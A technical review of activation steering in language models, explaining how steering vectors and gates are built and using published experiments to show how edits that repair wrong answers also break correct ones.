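# Over-correction in activation steering: how edits meant to repair wrong outputs damage correct ones

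## Steering vectors, and how repaired and broken answers are counted

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing its activations, the intermediate results it computes between input and output. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov et al., 2026) compares steering with older ways of adapting a trained model. Fine-tuning alters the weights, which are the values the model learned in training, and prompting alters the input. Steering leaves both unchanged, so an operator can switch the edit off at any moment. Researchers have used steering to influence tone and safety and to reduce factual errors.

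The last of these uses, pushing a model away from its mistakes, can also make correct answers wrong, because the edit usually acts on all of the model's answers. This damage is called over-correction. Whether an intervention is worthwhile depends on how many wrong answers it repairs and how many right ones it breaks, and both numbers depend on how often the model was right before the intervention.

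### What the edit acts on

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and write one token at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. Under "greedy" decoding, it always picks the most probable token.

In each round, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector, one for each token, is called the residual stream. A layer has two main parts. The attention mechanism, split into parallel units called heads, brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron transforms each token's vector separately. After the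 last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer for a given token. Because each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, anything a researcher adds at one layer becomes part of the input to every later layer. The effect on the output is harder to predict. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a fixed vector's effect depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows, so the same edit can do different things in different contexts.

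### Where a steering vector comes from

A steering vector is a direction in activation space that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. The method assumes that at least some concepts correspond to directions, so that moving an activation along one of them makes the output more truthful, for example, or more formal. Ostermann and colleagues call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis, and they do not claim that it holds for every concept, layer or model. Steering needs only approximate linearity, stable enough that moving activations in a given direction has a predictable effect.

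The most common recipe takes the difference between two averages. Researchers collect a set A of examples that show the behaviour they want to suppress and a set B of examples that show the behaviour they want to bring out. They run both sets through the model, record the activation of each example at one chosen layer, and subtract the mean of A from the mean of B, as *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out:

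v = mean activation over B − mean activation over A

Suppose activations had only two entries, with a mean of (2, 1) over true answers and (1, 3) over false ones. Subtracting the second mean from the first gives the steering vector (1, −2), which raises the first entry and lowers the second by twice as much. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common and leaves whatever distinguishes them, including differences the researchers did not intend, such as length or topic. Researchers normally choose the layer by trying several on held-out data.

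A second recipe uses a probe, a small model that predicts some property from activations. The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each entry of the activation h by a learned weight and sums the products into a score, w·h, where a high score means that the property is probably present. The weights w form a vector with as many entries as the activation. This vector points in the direction along which the score rises fastest, so researchers can use it directly as a steering vector. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) note in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* that the difference in means is also what one particular linear classifier would produce, provided that the activations scatter equally in all directions around the two means.

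Errors are harder to target with steering than toxicity or tone. Hedström and colleagues ask whether a model has a direction for "being wrong" that one could steer away from, and point out that errors take many forms and need not share a single concept. An arithmetic slip and a popular myth, for example, may have little in common inside the model, so a direction averaged over both would fit neither very well.

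### The same edit at every token

With a vector in hand, the edit itself is one line of arithmetic:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the edited one, and α is the steering strength, which sets the size of the edit. In the toy example, steering an activation of (1, 2) with α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 1). A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction, and α = 0 changes nothing. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, scales v to unit length and adds αv to the residual stream at layer 40, at every token position, while the model generates. It uses greedy decoding, so any difference between two outputs must come from α, not from random token choices.

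"Every token" means that the method adds the same vector each time the model predicts a token, whether that token is the date that determines if the answer is correct or the comma after it. The vector is also the same for every question. Some implementations add it at the prompt tokens as well, while others add it only at the tokens the model generates. *GAPS* (2026) describes the standard methods as "unconditional and dense" because they act at every generation step and on all dimensions of the activation. According to *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), most methods still apply their direction at every generated token, and fluency declines as the change in behaviour grows.

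The best-known always-on edit for truthfulness is Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They tested LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Probes on the model's activations could tell true answers from false ones with an accuracy 40 percentage points higher than the rate at which the model produced true answers itself. The middle of the network contained information about the truth that did not reach the output.

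To exploit this, they paired the questions with true and false answers, making 5,918 pairs, and trained one probe for each attention head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy on validation data. The researchers kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output along its "truthful" direction by 15 times the standard deviation of its activations along that direction. They repeated this for each token of the answer. They also compared both recipes for the direction, each at its own best strength, using a score that multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. Unmodified LLaMA-7B scored 30.5%. A random direction raised this to 31.2%, the probe weights to 34.8% and the difference in means to 42.3%. Evidently, a direction that detects falsehood well is not always the best one for steering away from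 it.

On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, ITI doubled the combined score from 32.5% to 65.1%. But as the steering strength α increased, the score first rose and then fell. A model can be perfectly truthful by replying "I have no comment" to everything, and Li and colleagues found that such replies varied with α. They recommended that users tune α to their own tolerance for untruthful replies.

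ITI in effect adds one constant vector per layer. Li and colleagues show how to write it permanently into the model's bias terms, the fixed numbers that a layer adds whatever its input. The edit is therefore the same for every question, whether or not the model was already going to answer correctly.

Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025) later objected in *Steering When Necessary* that ITI applies one strength to all generations and may thereby alter correct answers. Hedström and colleagues similarly argue that fixed strengths in general push too little in some cases and too much in others, and Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) state in *Hallucination as an Anomaly* that indiscriminate correction corrupts correct generations. In Cheng and colleagues' runs with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, ITI raised the share of truthful answers from 66.8% to 94.5% but cut the share of informative ones from 99.5% to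 80.6%. The combined score still rose from 66.5% to 76.1%. These totals are suggestive, but they don't show how many answers went from good to bad, which requires tracking each answer individually.

### Counting repairs and breakages

An evaluation runs the model on the same questions without the edit and then with it, and records whether each answer is correct. Each question falls into one of four groups: right both times, wrong both times, repaired (wrong, then right) or broken (right, then wrong). The fix rate F is the share of originally wrong answers that the edit makes right. The break rate B is the share of originally right answers that it makes wrong. Much of the difficulty in reading published results comes from forgetting that the two rates have different denominators.

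*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (2026), which studies steering in clinical document classification, reports both rates in this form, along with the net gain, which is repairs minus breakages. It leaves out documents on which the unsteered model gave no usable answer, and counts a failure to answer after steering as wrong. Counting those later failures as wrong is the right choice for measuring over-correction, since an edit that makes a correct answer unusable has broken it.

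Without paired records of this kind, we can only set limits on how many answers were repaired and how many were broken. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) works through a published case in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 arithmetic word problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. GPT-4 must have broken eight more answers than it repaired. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so it repaired between zero and nine and broke between eight and seventeen.

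The same reasoning applies to ITI. Li and colleagues report that it raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 89.6% to 91.1%, and they took this as a sign that the edit does no harm outside TruthfulQA. It did no harm on average, but a gain of 1.5 points is compatible with ITI breaking no right answers or, at the other extreme, breaking almost 10% of them while repairing every wrong one. That extreme is implausible, but a smaller amount of breakage is plausible.

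The two rates combine with the baseline accuracy a, the share of answers that are right without intervention, into a simple formula. Of N questions, the model originally answers aN correctly. The edit breaks a fraction B of them, which leaves aN(1 − B) right. The other (1 − a)N answers were wrong, and the edit repairs a fraction F of those, adding (1 − a)NF. Dividing the total by N gives

accuracy after intervention = a(1 − B) + (1 − a)F

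Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)F − aB. This formula doesn't depend on how steering works, so it holds for any intervention whose results we can score as right or wrong. An answer that changes from one error to another counts as neither repaired nor broken.

Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026) state the formula as a proposition in *HalluPrism* and draw a corollary from it. Each point of fix rate adds (1 − *a*) points of accuracy, and each point of break rate removes *a* points, so a one-point change in break rate affects accuracy more when *a* is above 0.5. At a baseline of 0.8, cutting the break rate by one point gains 0.8 points of accuracy, while raising the fix rate by one point gains only 0.2. Their example uses prompting rather than steering. They told a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, to think step by step about each of 340 questions on spatial relations. Accuracy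 dropped from 87.4% to 76.2%, and 15.5% of the originally correct answers became wrong. Those percentages correspond to 46 broken answers and 8 repaired ones. The instruction repaired nearly a fifth of the errors, but there were only 43 to repair.

Reitich puts the same relation as a break-even condition. The intervention helps only if

F > B × a/(1 − a)

The multiplier a/(1 − a) is 3 at a baseline of 75% and 19 at 95%. The fix rate F cannot exceed 1, so at a baseline of 95% no fix rate can make up for a break rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%.

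For example, a model with a = 0.8 answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and 200 incorrectly. An always-on edit with F = 0.3 and B = 0.1 would be three times as likely to repair a given wrong answer as to break a given right one. But it would repair 60 answers and break 80, lowering accuracy from 80% to 78%.

### What a gate changes

The obvious remedy is to intervene less often. A gate is a rule that decides whether, or how strongly, to intervene on a given prompt, token or activation dimension. It may be a plain switch, or it may scale the edit by the output of a probe. Its quality shows in two numbers: the share r of wrong answers on which it fires, which should be high, and the share q of right answers on which it fires, its false-alarm rate, which should be low. If the edit does its work only where the gate fires, the formula becomes

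accuracy after gated intervention = a(1 − qB) + (1 − a)rF

where F and B are now the rates at which the edit repairs and breaks the answers it actually touches.

If the example also has a gate that applies the edit to 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, the edit reaches 160 of the 200 wrong answers and repairs 30% of those, or 48. It also reaches 160 of the 800 right answers and breaks 16. The net loss of 20 becomes a net gain of 32, because the gate prevents 64 breakages and 12 repairs.

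If the model is more accurate, with a = 0.95, and everything else stays the same, only 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The gate fires on 40 of them, and steering repairs 12. The gate also fires on 190 of the 950 right answers, and steering breaks 19, for a net loss of 7 right answers.

| Baseline accuracy | Edit applied to | Repaired | Broken | Net | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | every answer | 60 | 80 | −20 | 78.0% |
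| 80% | gated answers | 48 | 16 | +32 | 83.2% |
| 95% | every answer | 15 | 95 | −80 | 87.0% |
| 95% | gated answers | 12 | 19 | −7 | 94.3% |

At 95% the gate is still far better than no gate. It is just not as good as leaving the model alone.

The example assumes that the edit would break 10% of right answers whether or not the gate fires on them, and that the wrong answers the gate catches are as easy to repair as those it misses. Both assumptions are doubtful. A gate that looks for signs of error will fire on right answers that resemble errors, perhaps those the model only just got right, and these may break more easily than most, which would make the gated edit do worse than in the example. The errors it catches may also be easier to repair than most, which would make it do better.

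The break rate among touched answers can be far above 10%. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, steered small language models as they decided whether to call an external tool, ask the user for more information, answer directly or decline. On a test split of 548 items, Phi-3.5-mini made 264 correct decisions before steering. The gate fired on 93 of these, and 52 broke, which is 19.7% of all correct decisions and 55.9% of those the edit touched. The gate's confidence did not help predict which decisions would survive. Even with the threshold raised to 0.9, more than half of the touched decisions broke. A stricter threshold on such a gate therefore cannot be relied on to spare the fragile cases, and F and B need to be measured on the answers where the gate fires. These results do not test independence directly, because nobody steered the other 171 correct decisions.

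The intervention nonetheless repaired 107 decisions, for a net gain of 55. Repairs outnumbered breakages because the model was initially wrong slightly more often than right. At the same overall repair and breakage rates, a model with a baseline accuracy of 80% would have about 75 repairs and 158 breakages per thousand decisions.

A better model may not have the same rates. Reitich found that they can vary greatly with the setting. In one test, two models each re-solved 500 arithmetic problems after being shown the other's worked solutions. Llama 3.2, shown Mistral's solutions, repaired 32 of its 81 errors and broke 114 of its 419 correct answers. Mistral, shown Llama's, repaired 263 of 327 errors and broke 10 of 173 correct answers. Holding F and B fixed while a rises therefore isolates the effect of the baseline but does not predict the results for a particular model.

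In the 1,000-question example, each firing of the gate on a wrong answer repairs 0.3 answers on average, and each firing on a right answer breaks 0.1, so gains and losses balance when one in four firings is on a wrong answer. At a baseline accuracy of 80%, half of the firings are on wrong answers. At 95%, only 40 of 230 are, or 17%, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones that can trigger the gate. A more accurate model therefore needs a more precise gate. If the gate still catches 80% of the errors, the intervention produces a net gain only when the false-alarm rate is below 60% at a baseline of 80%, 12.6% at 95%, and 2.4% at 99%.

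## How an edit damages an answer that was already correct

A break rate measures how often steering damages correct answers, but it doesn't show why. The steering direction may carry something that correct answers also need. The edit may be large enough to disturb the model whatever its direction. Or an edit that would do little harm once may do a lot when repeated at every token. Each cause would need a different fix (a better direction, a smaller edit, or fewer edits), so it matters which of them the experiments support.

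### Directions that right and wrong answers share

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, looked for errors that steering ought to be able to repair because the model usually answers the same questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 10,178 multiple-choice medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark ten times each, with step-by-step reasoning. Liu uses "overthinking" as a label, not a diagnosis, for the wrong answers on questions the model got right in at least six of the ten attempts. These made up 31% of all wrong answers.

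The best probe distinguished overthinking failures from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. It was only 71.6% accurate at distinguishing them from other wrong answers, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

Liu then turned these signals into edits and tested 29 configurations, including difference-in-means vectors, probe weights, vectors added at three or five layers at once, vectors computed from the end of the question before any reasoning, and combinations of up to five directions. On the 1,273 test questions (1,175 for some of the probe-based edits), none raised accuracy reliably and several lowered it. The table shows four of the 29, followed by two edits of other kinds. The rates in the last row are calculated from Liu's counts.

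| Edit | Change in accuracy (points) | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for the detected type of failure, α = 1.5 | −0.2 | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| Overthinking probe, α = 1.5 | +1.5 | 36.0% | 15.8% |
| Overthinking probe, α = 3 | −3.8 | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Direction shared by all types of failure, α = 1.5 | −12.1 | 28.2% | 33.7% |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 31.3% | 20.7% |
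| Learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 | 33.1% | 12.2% |

The fix rates all lie between 28% and 36%, while the break rates range from 12% to 34%. Because baseline accuracy is near 65%, each percentage point of break rate also affects almost twice as many answers as a point of fix rate. The break rates therefore largely determine which edits help. The edit in the first row repaired about 142 answers and broke about 144, so accuracy barely changed.

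Some of these changes would have happened without steering, because the model picked its tokens with a little randomness. Its unsteered score varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run. Liu does not report how many answers differ between two unsteered runs, so the break rates overstate the damage by an unknown amount. But the randomness affects every row and can hardly explain why one edit broke 33.7% of correct answers and another 15.8%.

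The most harmful edit pushed every answer toward the average correct answer, repairing roughly 125 answers and breaking roughly 279. Liu sorted the wrong answers into overthinking, missing knowledge and faulty logic. For each type, subtracting the mean activation of the wrong answers from that of the correct answers gives a vector that points from failure to success. The three vectors point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical directions, 0 a right angle), and the edit steered along their average.

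To measure the overlap, Liu defines a specificity ratio. It splits the vector v for one type of failure into a part along the shared direction and a remainder r at right angles to it:

specificity = |r|² / |v|²

If the shared direction ran along the first axis, the vector (3, 1) would have the remainder (0, 1) and a specificity of 1/10. Overthinking has a specificity of 0.119, so about 88% of its vector's squared length lies along the shared direction. Refusal, the tendency to decline a request, has a specificity of 0.999. Steering toward refusal with the same code raised the number of refusals on 50 borderline prompts from 4 to as many as 9. Liu suggests that the refusal direction is largely separate, so steering along it does not disturb other computations, whereas steering against overthinking disturbs whatever else uses the shared direction.

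The contrast is weaker than it looks from the two numbers. The three vectors that define the shared direction include overthinking but not refusal, and almost any unrelated vector in a space of 4,096 dimensions, even a random one, would score close to 1. When Liu added refusal to the average as a fourth vector, the ratios became 0.335 for overthinking and 0.851 for refusal, a much smaller difference. Two directions are also too few to show that the ratio predicts whether steering works. In a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio for overthinking is similarly low (0.152) and none of nine configurations helped, but steering along its shared direction did no harm either (+0.5 points at the same strength).

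A low ratio shows only that the vectors overlap. To find out whether the model uses the overthinking direction when it answers correctly, Liu erased it. Erasure removes the part of each activation h that lies along a direction d of length 1:

h′ = h − (h·d)d

Removing the direction repaired 131 answers but broke 177, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. This suggests that the direction carried more than the error, since removing the error alone should have helped or made no difference. On a subset of 300 questions, removing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, while erasing ten random directions, one at a time, raised it by 0.3 points on average and never lowered it by more than 2.0.

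Liu concludes that the damage is specific to the direction. That is probably right, but the controls match the overthinking erasure only in the number of directions removed, not in the size of the change. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions holds on average 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, so erasing it typically removes a component about 1/64 (1.6%) as long as the activation. Erasing the overthinking direction may well have caused a larger change.

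Even if the damage is specific, it has two possible explanations. The overthinking signal may happen to share a direction with computations that correct answers depend on, in which case a finer edit could in principle separate them. Or the direction may itself be part of correct reasoning, in which case any disturbance of it, even by a finer edit, would do harm. Liu regards the data as equally consistent with both explanations.

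A learned edit did somewhat better than the fixed vectors. Liu trained a small network to read the activation at one layer, compress it to 64 numbers and compute a correction to add. The training moved overthinking activations toward the mean of the correct ones and penalised changes to activations that were already correct, so the size and direction of the correction depend on the activation. The edit repaired 140 answers and broke 104, raising accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7%. Liu reports the break rate as 8.2% of all questions, which is 12.2% of the originally correct answers. The fix rate is about the same as for the fixed vectors, so the gain comes mostly from breaking fewer correct answers.

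This result is encouraging, but it rests on one comparison (p = 0.025), and the gain is smaller than the spread between unsteered runs. It also does not settle which explanation is right, because an edit that learns to leave correct activations alone would break fewer answers whether the direction is shared or essential.

Using a probe to switch a fixed vector on and off, or to scale it, did not produce results reliably different from those of the unsteered model. In a test on 300 questions, of which the unsteered model answered 180 correctly, constant steering repaired 39 answers and broke 63. When Liu steered only at tokens where a probe's estimated chance of a correct answer was below 0.3, the edit repaired 35 answers and broke 31, about half as many as constant steering broke. Scaling the vector by the probe's output repaired 45 and broke 37.

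The probe was also a poor gate in this setting. It was trained on the last token of finished answers, and on unfinished ones it estimated the chance of success at below 0.5 for 93% of tokens and below 0.3 for 61%, so the edit stayed on most of the time. The probe's confidence about a question also did not help predict whether steering would improve the answer (r = −0.002).

A similar gap between detecting an error and repairing it appears in models that answer questions about images. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, studied questions such as which of two overlapping shapes is in front. The models often answered correctly when they had to reply at once but wrongly after writing out their reasoning. Zhang trained a probe on the activation at the word where the model states the spatial relation. In three models, the probe recovered the true order with 88% to 93% balanced accuracy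 (the average of the accuracies on the two possible orders), even among answers that all made the same claim. The activations therefore encoded the correct order even when the model wrote the wrong one, but steering along the probe's direction brought no net gain in accuracy.

### Using the signal without an edit

A signal that cannot repair an answer may still help decide whether to trust it. To decide which answers to withhold, Liu used a probe trained to predict correctness. The probe's AUROC on the test set was 0.610. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of five simpler measures, based on the model's token probabilities or the length of its activations, reached 0.569.

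When the model gave only the 60% of answers that the probe rated highest, 72.3% of them were right, 5.5 points more than when it answered everything. Abstention cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one, but roughly 300 of the about 509 withheld answers were correct. A user who needs an answer to every question would do better with a majority vote over ten attempts, which scored 72.7% in Liu's tests but took ten times as much computation.

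### The size of the push

A large enough change to the activations, in any direction, must do damage, because the later layers learned to process ordinary activations and training did not prepare them for very unusual ones. This matters in practice only if the edits researchers use are that large.

Liu's results on whether stronger edits do more damage are mixed. Doubling the strength α for the overthinking probe raised the break rate from 15.8% to 22.4% and slightly lowered the fix rate. Another set of probe-based edits lowered accuracy by 0.4, 1.0 and 3.0 points at α = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. But doubling α from 1.5 to 3 made almost no difference for the vectors specific to each type of failure, which changed accuracy by −0.2 and +0.2 points. At α = 1.5, the push was already about 17% of the length of the residual stream.

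Much larger losses occur when researchers steer with the features of a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network is trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in activation space, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as formal language. In theory, raising or lowering a few features should give finer control than adding an averaged vector.

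In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that chooses the features automatically. Given a request such as "be funny", it generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the features that distinguish them and calculates how strongly to set each one. They tested 14 such requests on 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. Accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 85.5% to 73.4% on one with 70 billion.

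These figures are net of any repairs, but the accuracy formula shows that Auto Steer must have broken at least 28% or so of the smaller model's correct answers and 14% of the larger model's. Both percentages would be higher if it also repaired some wrong answers.

Part of this damage was a general loss of coherence. Sprejer and colleagues had another language model rate each response for coherence on a five-point scale, and the smaller model's average fell from 4.57 to 2.24. Responses without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. The losses also varied widely with the requested style. On the smaller model, accuracy was 60.8% with steering toward concise answers, 32.2% for humorous ones and 24.7% for educational ones.

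When Sprejer and colleagues asked for the same behaviours in the prompt, accuracy was 66.2% and 86.9%, slightly higher than with no request. The losses must therefore come from the intervention on the activations rather than from the behaviours themselves. These comparisons cannot show whether the features had the wrong directions or the tool applied them too strongly.

A random edit of the same size can help separate the effect of the chosen direction from the effect of the edit's size. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) used this control in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They edited the activations of five models at the point where each was about to repeat a wrong minus sign in a calculation. The chosen direction changed nearly a third of those signs to plus, while a random edit of the same size changed 1 of 923. The random edit also had no visible effect on correct signs.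 ITI's random direction also barely changed the TruthfulQA score.

At these strengths, an edit's size alone does little damage, and a strong edit does harm mainly when it changes the activations along a direction the model uses. This result cannot be generalized to every setting, because Agarwal and colleagues edited a single token, while a reasoning model under constant steering may receive the same edit a thousand times.

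### Repeating the edit

Repeating an edit across tokens should make it more likely to damage a correct answer. If each edited token had an independent 1% chance of derailing the answer, the chance of at least one derailment over 50 tokens would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Attention also lets later tokens draw on the edited activations of earlier ones, so the effects of the edits may build up. Repairs probably don't accumulate as easily, since later edits can still derail an answer that an earlier one corrected. However, the chances are not really independent, and a model can sometimes recover from a mistake.

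In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tested repetition on ChainSearch, a game in which the model has to reach a target by combining numbers from a set of six. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. If it multiplies 6 by 75 instead, it can't reach the target with the remaining numbers and has to write "BACK" to return to an earlier position. A program can check after each move whether the target can still be reached.

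They trained a model with only 3 million parameters on this game, and it solved 71% of test problems. Probes on its activations predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. These probes did far better than the medical ones, so if steering fails here, a weak signal cannot be the reason.

Nwadike and colleagues built steering directions from probe weights and from differences in means, and also optimised a vector directly to make correct final answers more likely. In their main tests on attention heads, no edit repaired more than 5 of 256 problems. At its best, the difference-in-means vector repaired 5 answers and broke 4 correct ones, while the optimised vector repaired 5 and broke 3. Steering all 22 available heads with probe weights repaired 3 and broke 7. Reversing the sign of the difference-in-means vector did not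 consistently reverse its effect, which does not fit well with the idea that the vector points from "wrong" to "right".

The test of repetition compared three schedules on 512 problems each. Single steering applied the edit once, before the first arithmetic step, and repeated steering applied it before every step. Multipoint steering also applied it after each step's result and each return to an earlier position. More frequent steering changed more outcomes, and most of the additional changes were for the worse. Multipoint steering produced the largest increases in breakages.

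This supports the argument that repetition adds damage, with some qualifications. At a baseline of 71%, about 364 of the 512 problems start out right and 148 wrong. Even an edit with no bias toward error, which flipped right and wrong answers at the same rate, would therefore break about 2.5 answers for every one it repaired. Multipoint steering also differs from repeated steering in where it acts as well as how often, so comparing repeated with single steering is the cleaner test of frequency. Finally, the model is very small, and larger ones may recover better from a disturbance or have longer answers in which to go wrong.

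### One edited token can be enough

Steering can break a correct answer even without repetition, though repetition adds damage. The clearest evidence is the study of signs by Agarwal and colleagues, which used calculations where a single character determines the result. In one, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated the determinant of a 4×4 matrix (a number computed from its entries by a long sum of products). It wrote a minus where the rule requires a plus and did everything else correctly, so it got 323 instead of 83.

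The researchers collected such errors from five models on two tasks, determinants and integration by parts, along with correct solutions for comparison. They then used teacher forcing, feeding each solution back token by token to the model that had written it, so that the text before the sign was the same as the first time. They edited the activations only at the position just before the sign and checked whether plus or minus now had the higher score. Because the earlier text was fixed, differences in what the model would have written there could not affect the result.

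The edit targets a few late layers that push the model toward its choice of sign. Where m is the output of one layer's perceptron and d is a direction of length 1 that favours a minus, it computes

m′ = m − α(m·d)d

With α = 1, the edit removes the layer's push toward minus. With α = 3, the strongest setting, it leaves a push twice as large in the opposite direction. The table shows the results for determinants at α = 3.

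| Model | Wrong minus signs changed | Correct minus signs broken | Correct plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

Llama's results are the most extreme. The edit broke 131 of Llama's 138 correct minus signs and none of its 72 correct plus signs. It changed 42 of the minus signs in the error group, and 9 of those changes did harm. In all four models on which the edit had much effect, it broke correct minus signs at a higher rate than it changed wrong ones.

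Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction represents "minus" and doesn't distinguish a wrong minus from a right one. They also found that the same late layers write the sign in correct and incorrect solutions. Liu suspected this kind of overlap in medical reasoning, where it is much harder to see. Because the edit can't tell the two cases apart, removing a minus repairs an answer that should have had a plus but ruins one where the minus was correct.

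Mistral does not fit this explanation, since it lost most of its correct plus signs too. The results for integration by parts are also more varied. The edit changed 21 of Llama's 26 wrong minus signs and broke all 24 of its correct ones. For Gemma it changed 33 of 61 wrong signs and broke 64 of 175 correct ones. For Qwen it changed 13 of 35 and broke none, so an edit can sometimes repair wrong answers without breaking correct ones, even when its direction does not represent correctness.

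Some of this variation probably comes from differences in how strongly the models favor one sign over the other. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. An edit changes the sign only if it overcomes the lead of one logit over the other, so a correct answer with a narrow lead is easier to break than one with a wide lead. In Phi's determinant errors the median lead was 17.8, several times larger than in the other models, and about 15 layers contributed to it. The edit repaired almost none of Phi's errors and broke almost none of its correct answers.

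Agarwal and colleagues scored only the sign, and in the main tests the model did not write a new solution. Zhang's work on images suggests that a model that kept writing would often leave the wrong sign uncorrected, though it might sometimes notice and fix it. Qwen3-VL-32B got 96.4% of a set of depth questions right when answering directly. When Zhang replaced the first spatial claim in its written reasoning with a false one and let it continue, accuracy fell to 17.6%, although the model still had the image, which contradicted the claim. Zhang edited the text, but an activation edit that produces one false statement would leave the model in the same position.

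The number of edited tokens is therefore a poor guide to the damage. In one of Liu's supplementary tests, steering the whole medical answer lowered accuracy by 7 points, as did steering only the second half, while steering only the first half lowered it by 11. That difference may be chance, but halving the number of edits clearly did not halve the harm. Steering every token has other drawbacks, including less fluent text, but much of its danger to correct answers may come from always including the few tokens on which the answer depends. Editing fewer tokens protects a correct answer only if it leaves those tokens unedited.

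## Gates that read the context

Many edits suit only one kind of input. For example, a vector that makes a model refuse requests helps with dangerous requests but harms its responses to safe ones. A context gate checks the prompt, or the text so far, for the condition that calls for the edit, and steers only or mainly when it finds it. The gate does not predict whether the model is about to make a mistake, so it protects correct answers only if they mostly occur in text that lacks the condition.

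### A switch set by the prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) introduced CAST in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. The method uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v is an ordinary steering vector, here one that induces refusal. The condition vector c represents the kind of prompt that should trigger v. To find c, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a harmless instruction from the Alpaca dataset. They then took the direction along which the activations of the two sets vary most.

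CAST works in four steps:

1. The model processes the prompt, and CAST takes the activation h at a chosen layer.
2. It finds the part of h that lies along c and computes the cosine similarity between h and that part. If c = (1, 0) and h = (3, 4), the part along c is (3, 0) and the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.
3. It compares the similarity with a threshold θ.
4. If the similarity falls on the triggering side of θ, CAST adds αv at several later layers for every token of the reply. Otherwise it adds nothing.

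The edit triggers when the similarity is above or below a threshold, depending on the layer. An automatic search picks the layer, threshold and direction that best separate the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. For Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the search chose layer 7 and set the edit to trigger at similarities below 0.048.

CAST checks its condition only once, on the prompt. If the prompt meets the condition, CAST steers every token of the reply. If it doesn't, the model runs exactly as it would without CAST, so CAST cannot damage a correct answer.

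Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. Steering on every prompt raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 98.0%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 91.8%. With CAST, the model refused 83.3% of harmful prompts and 2.4% of harmless ones. CAST increased harmless refusals most in Zephyr, which refused 1 of the 500 harmless prompts without steering and 34 with CAST. Since Zephyr refused almost all of them when steering was always on, CAST probably turned steering on for about 7%.

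These figures measure one form of over-correction, refusing a harmless request that the model would otherwise have answered. But Lee and colleagues counted refusals and did not check whether the answers were correct.

### Errors near the threshold and far from it

A yes-or-no switch can treat two nearly identical prompts in opposite ways. At Hermes 2 Pro's threshold, a prompt with a similarity of 0.047 gets the full refusal vector at every token, and one with 0.049 gets nothing. If the first prompt is harmless, the model will very likely refuse it anyway. Lowering the threshold would leave that prompt unsteered, but would also let through any harmful prompts with similar scores.

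How often this happens depends on how cleanly the condition separates the two kinds of text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) applied CAST to toxic language in three models, and the best settings reached F1 scores of only 70% to 73%. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a gate catches with the share of its firings that are correct. On a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, a gate that always fires scores 67%, so these gates were not much better than steering every text. In Gemma 2 the gate rarely fired, and toxicity fell only from 18.5% to 14.1%.

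Users of CAST can also combine conditions, for example to refuse a request if it concerns hate speech or legal advice. Each added condition can cause more false alarms. If five conditions each fired independently on 2% of ordinary prompts, together they would affect almost 10% of them.

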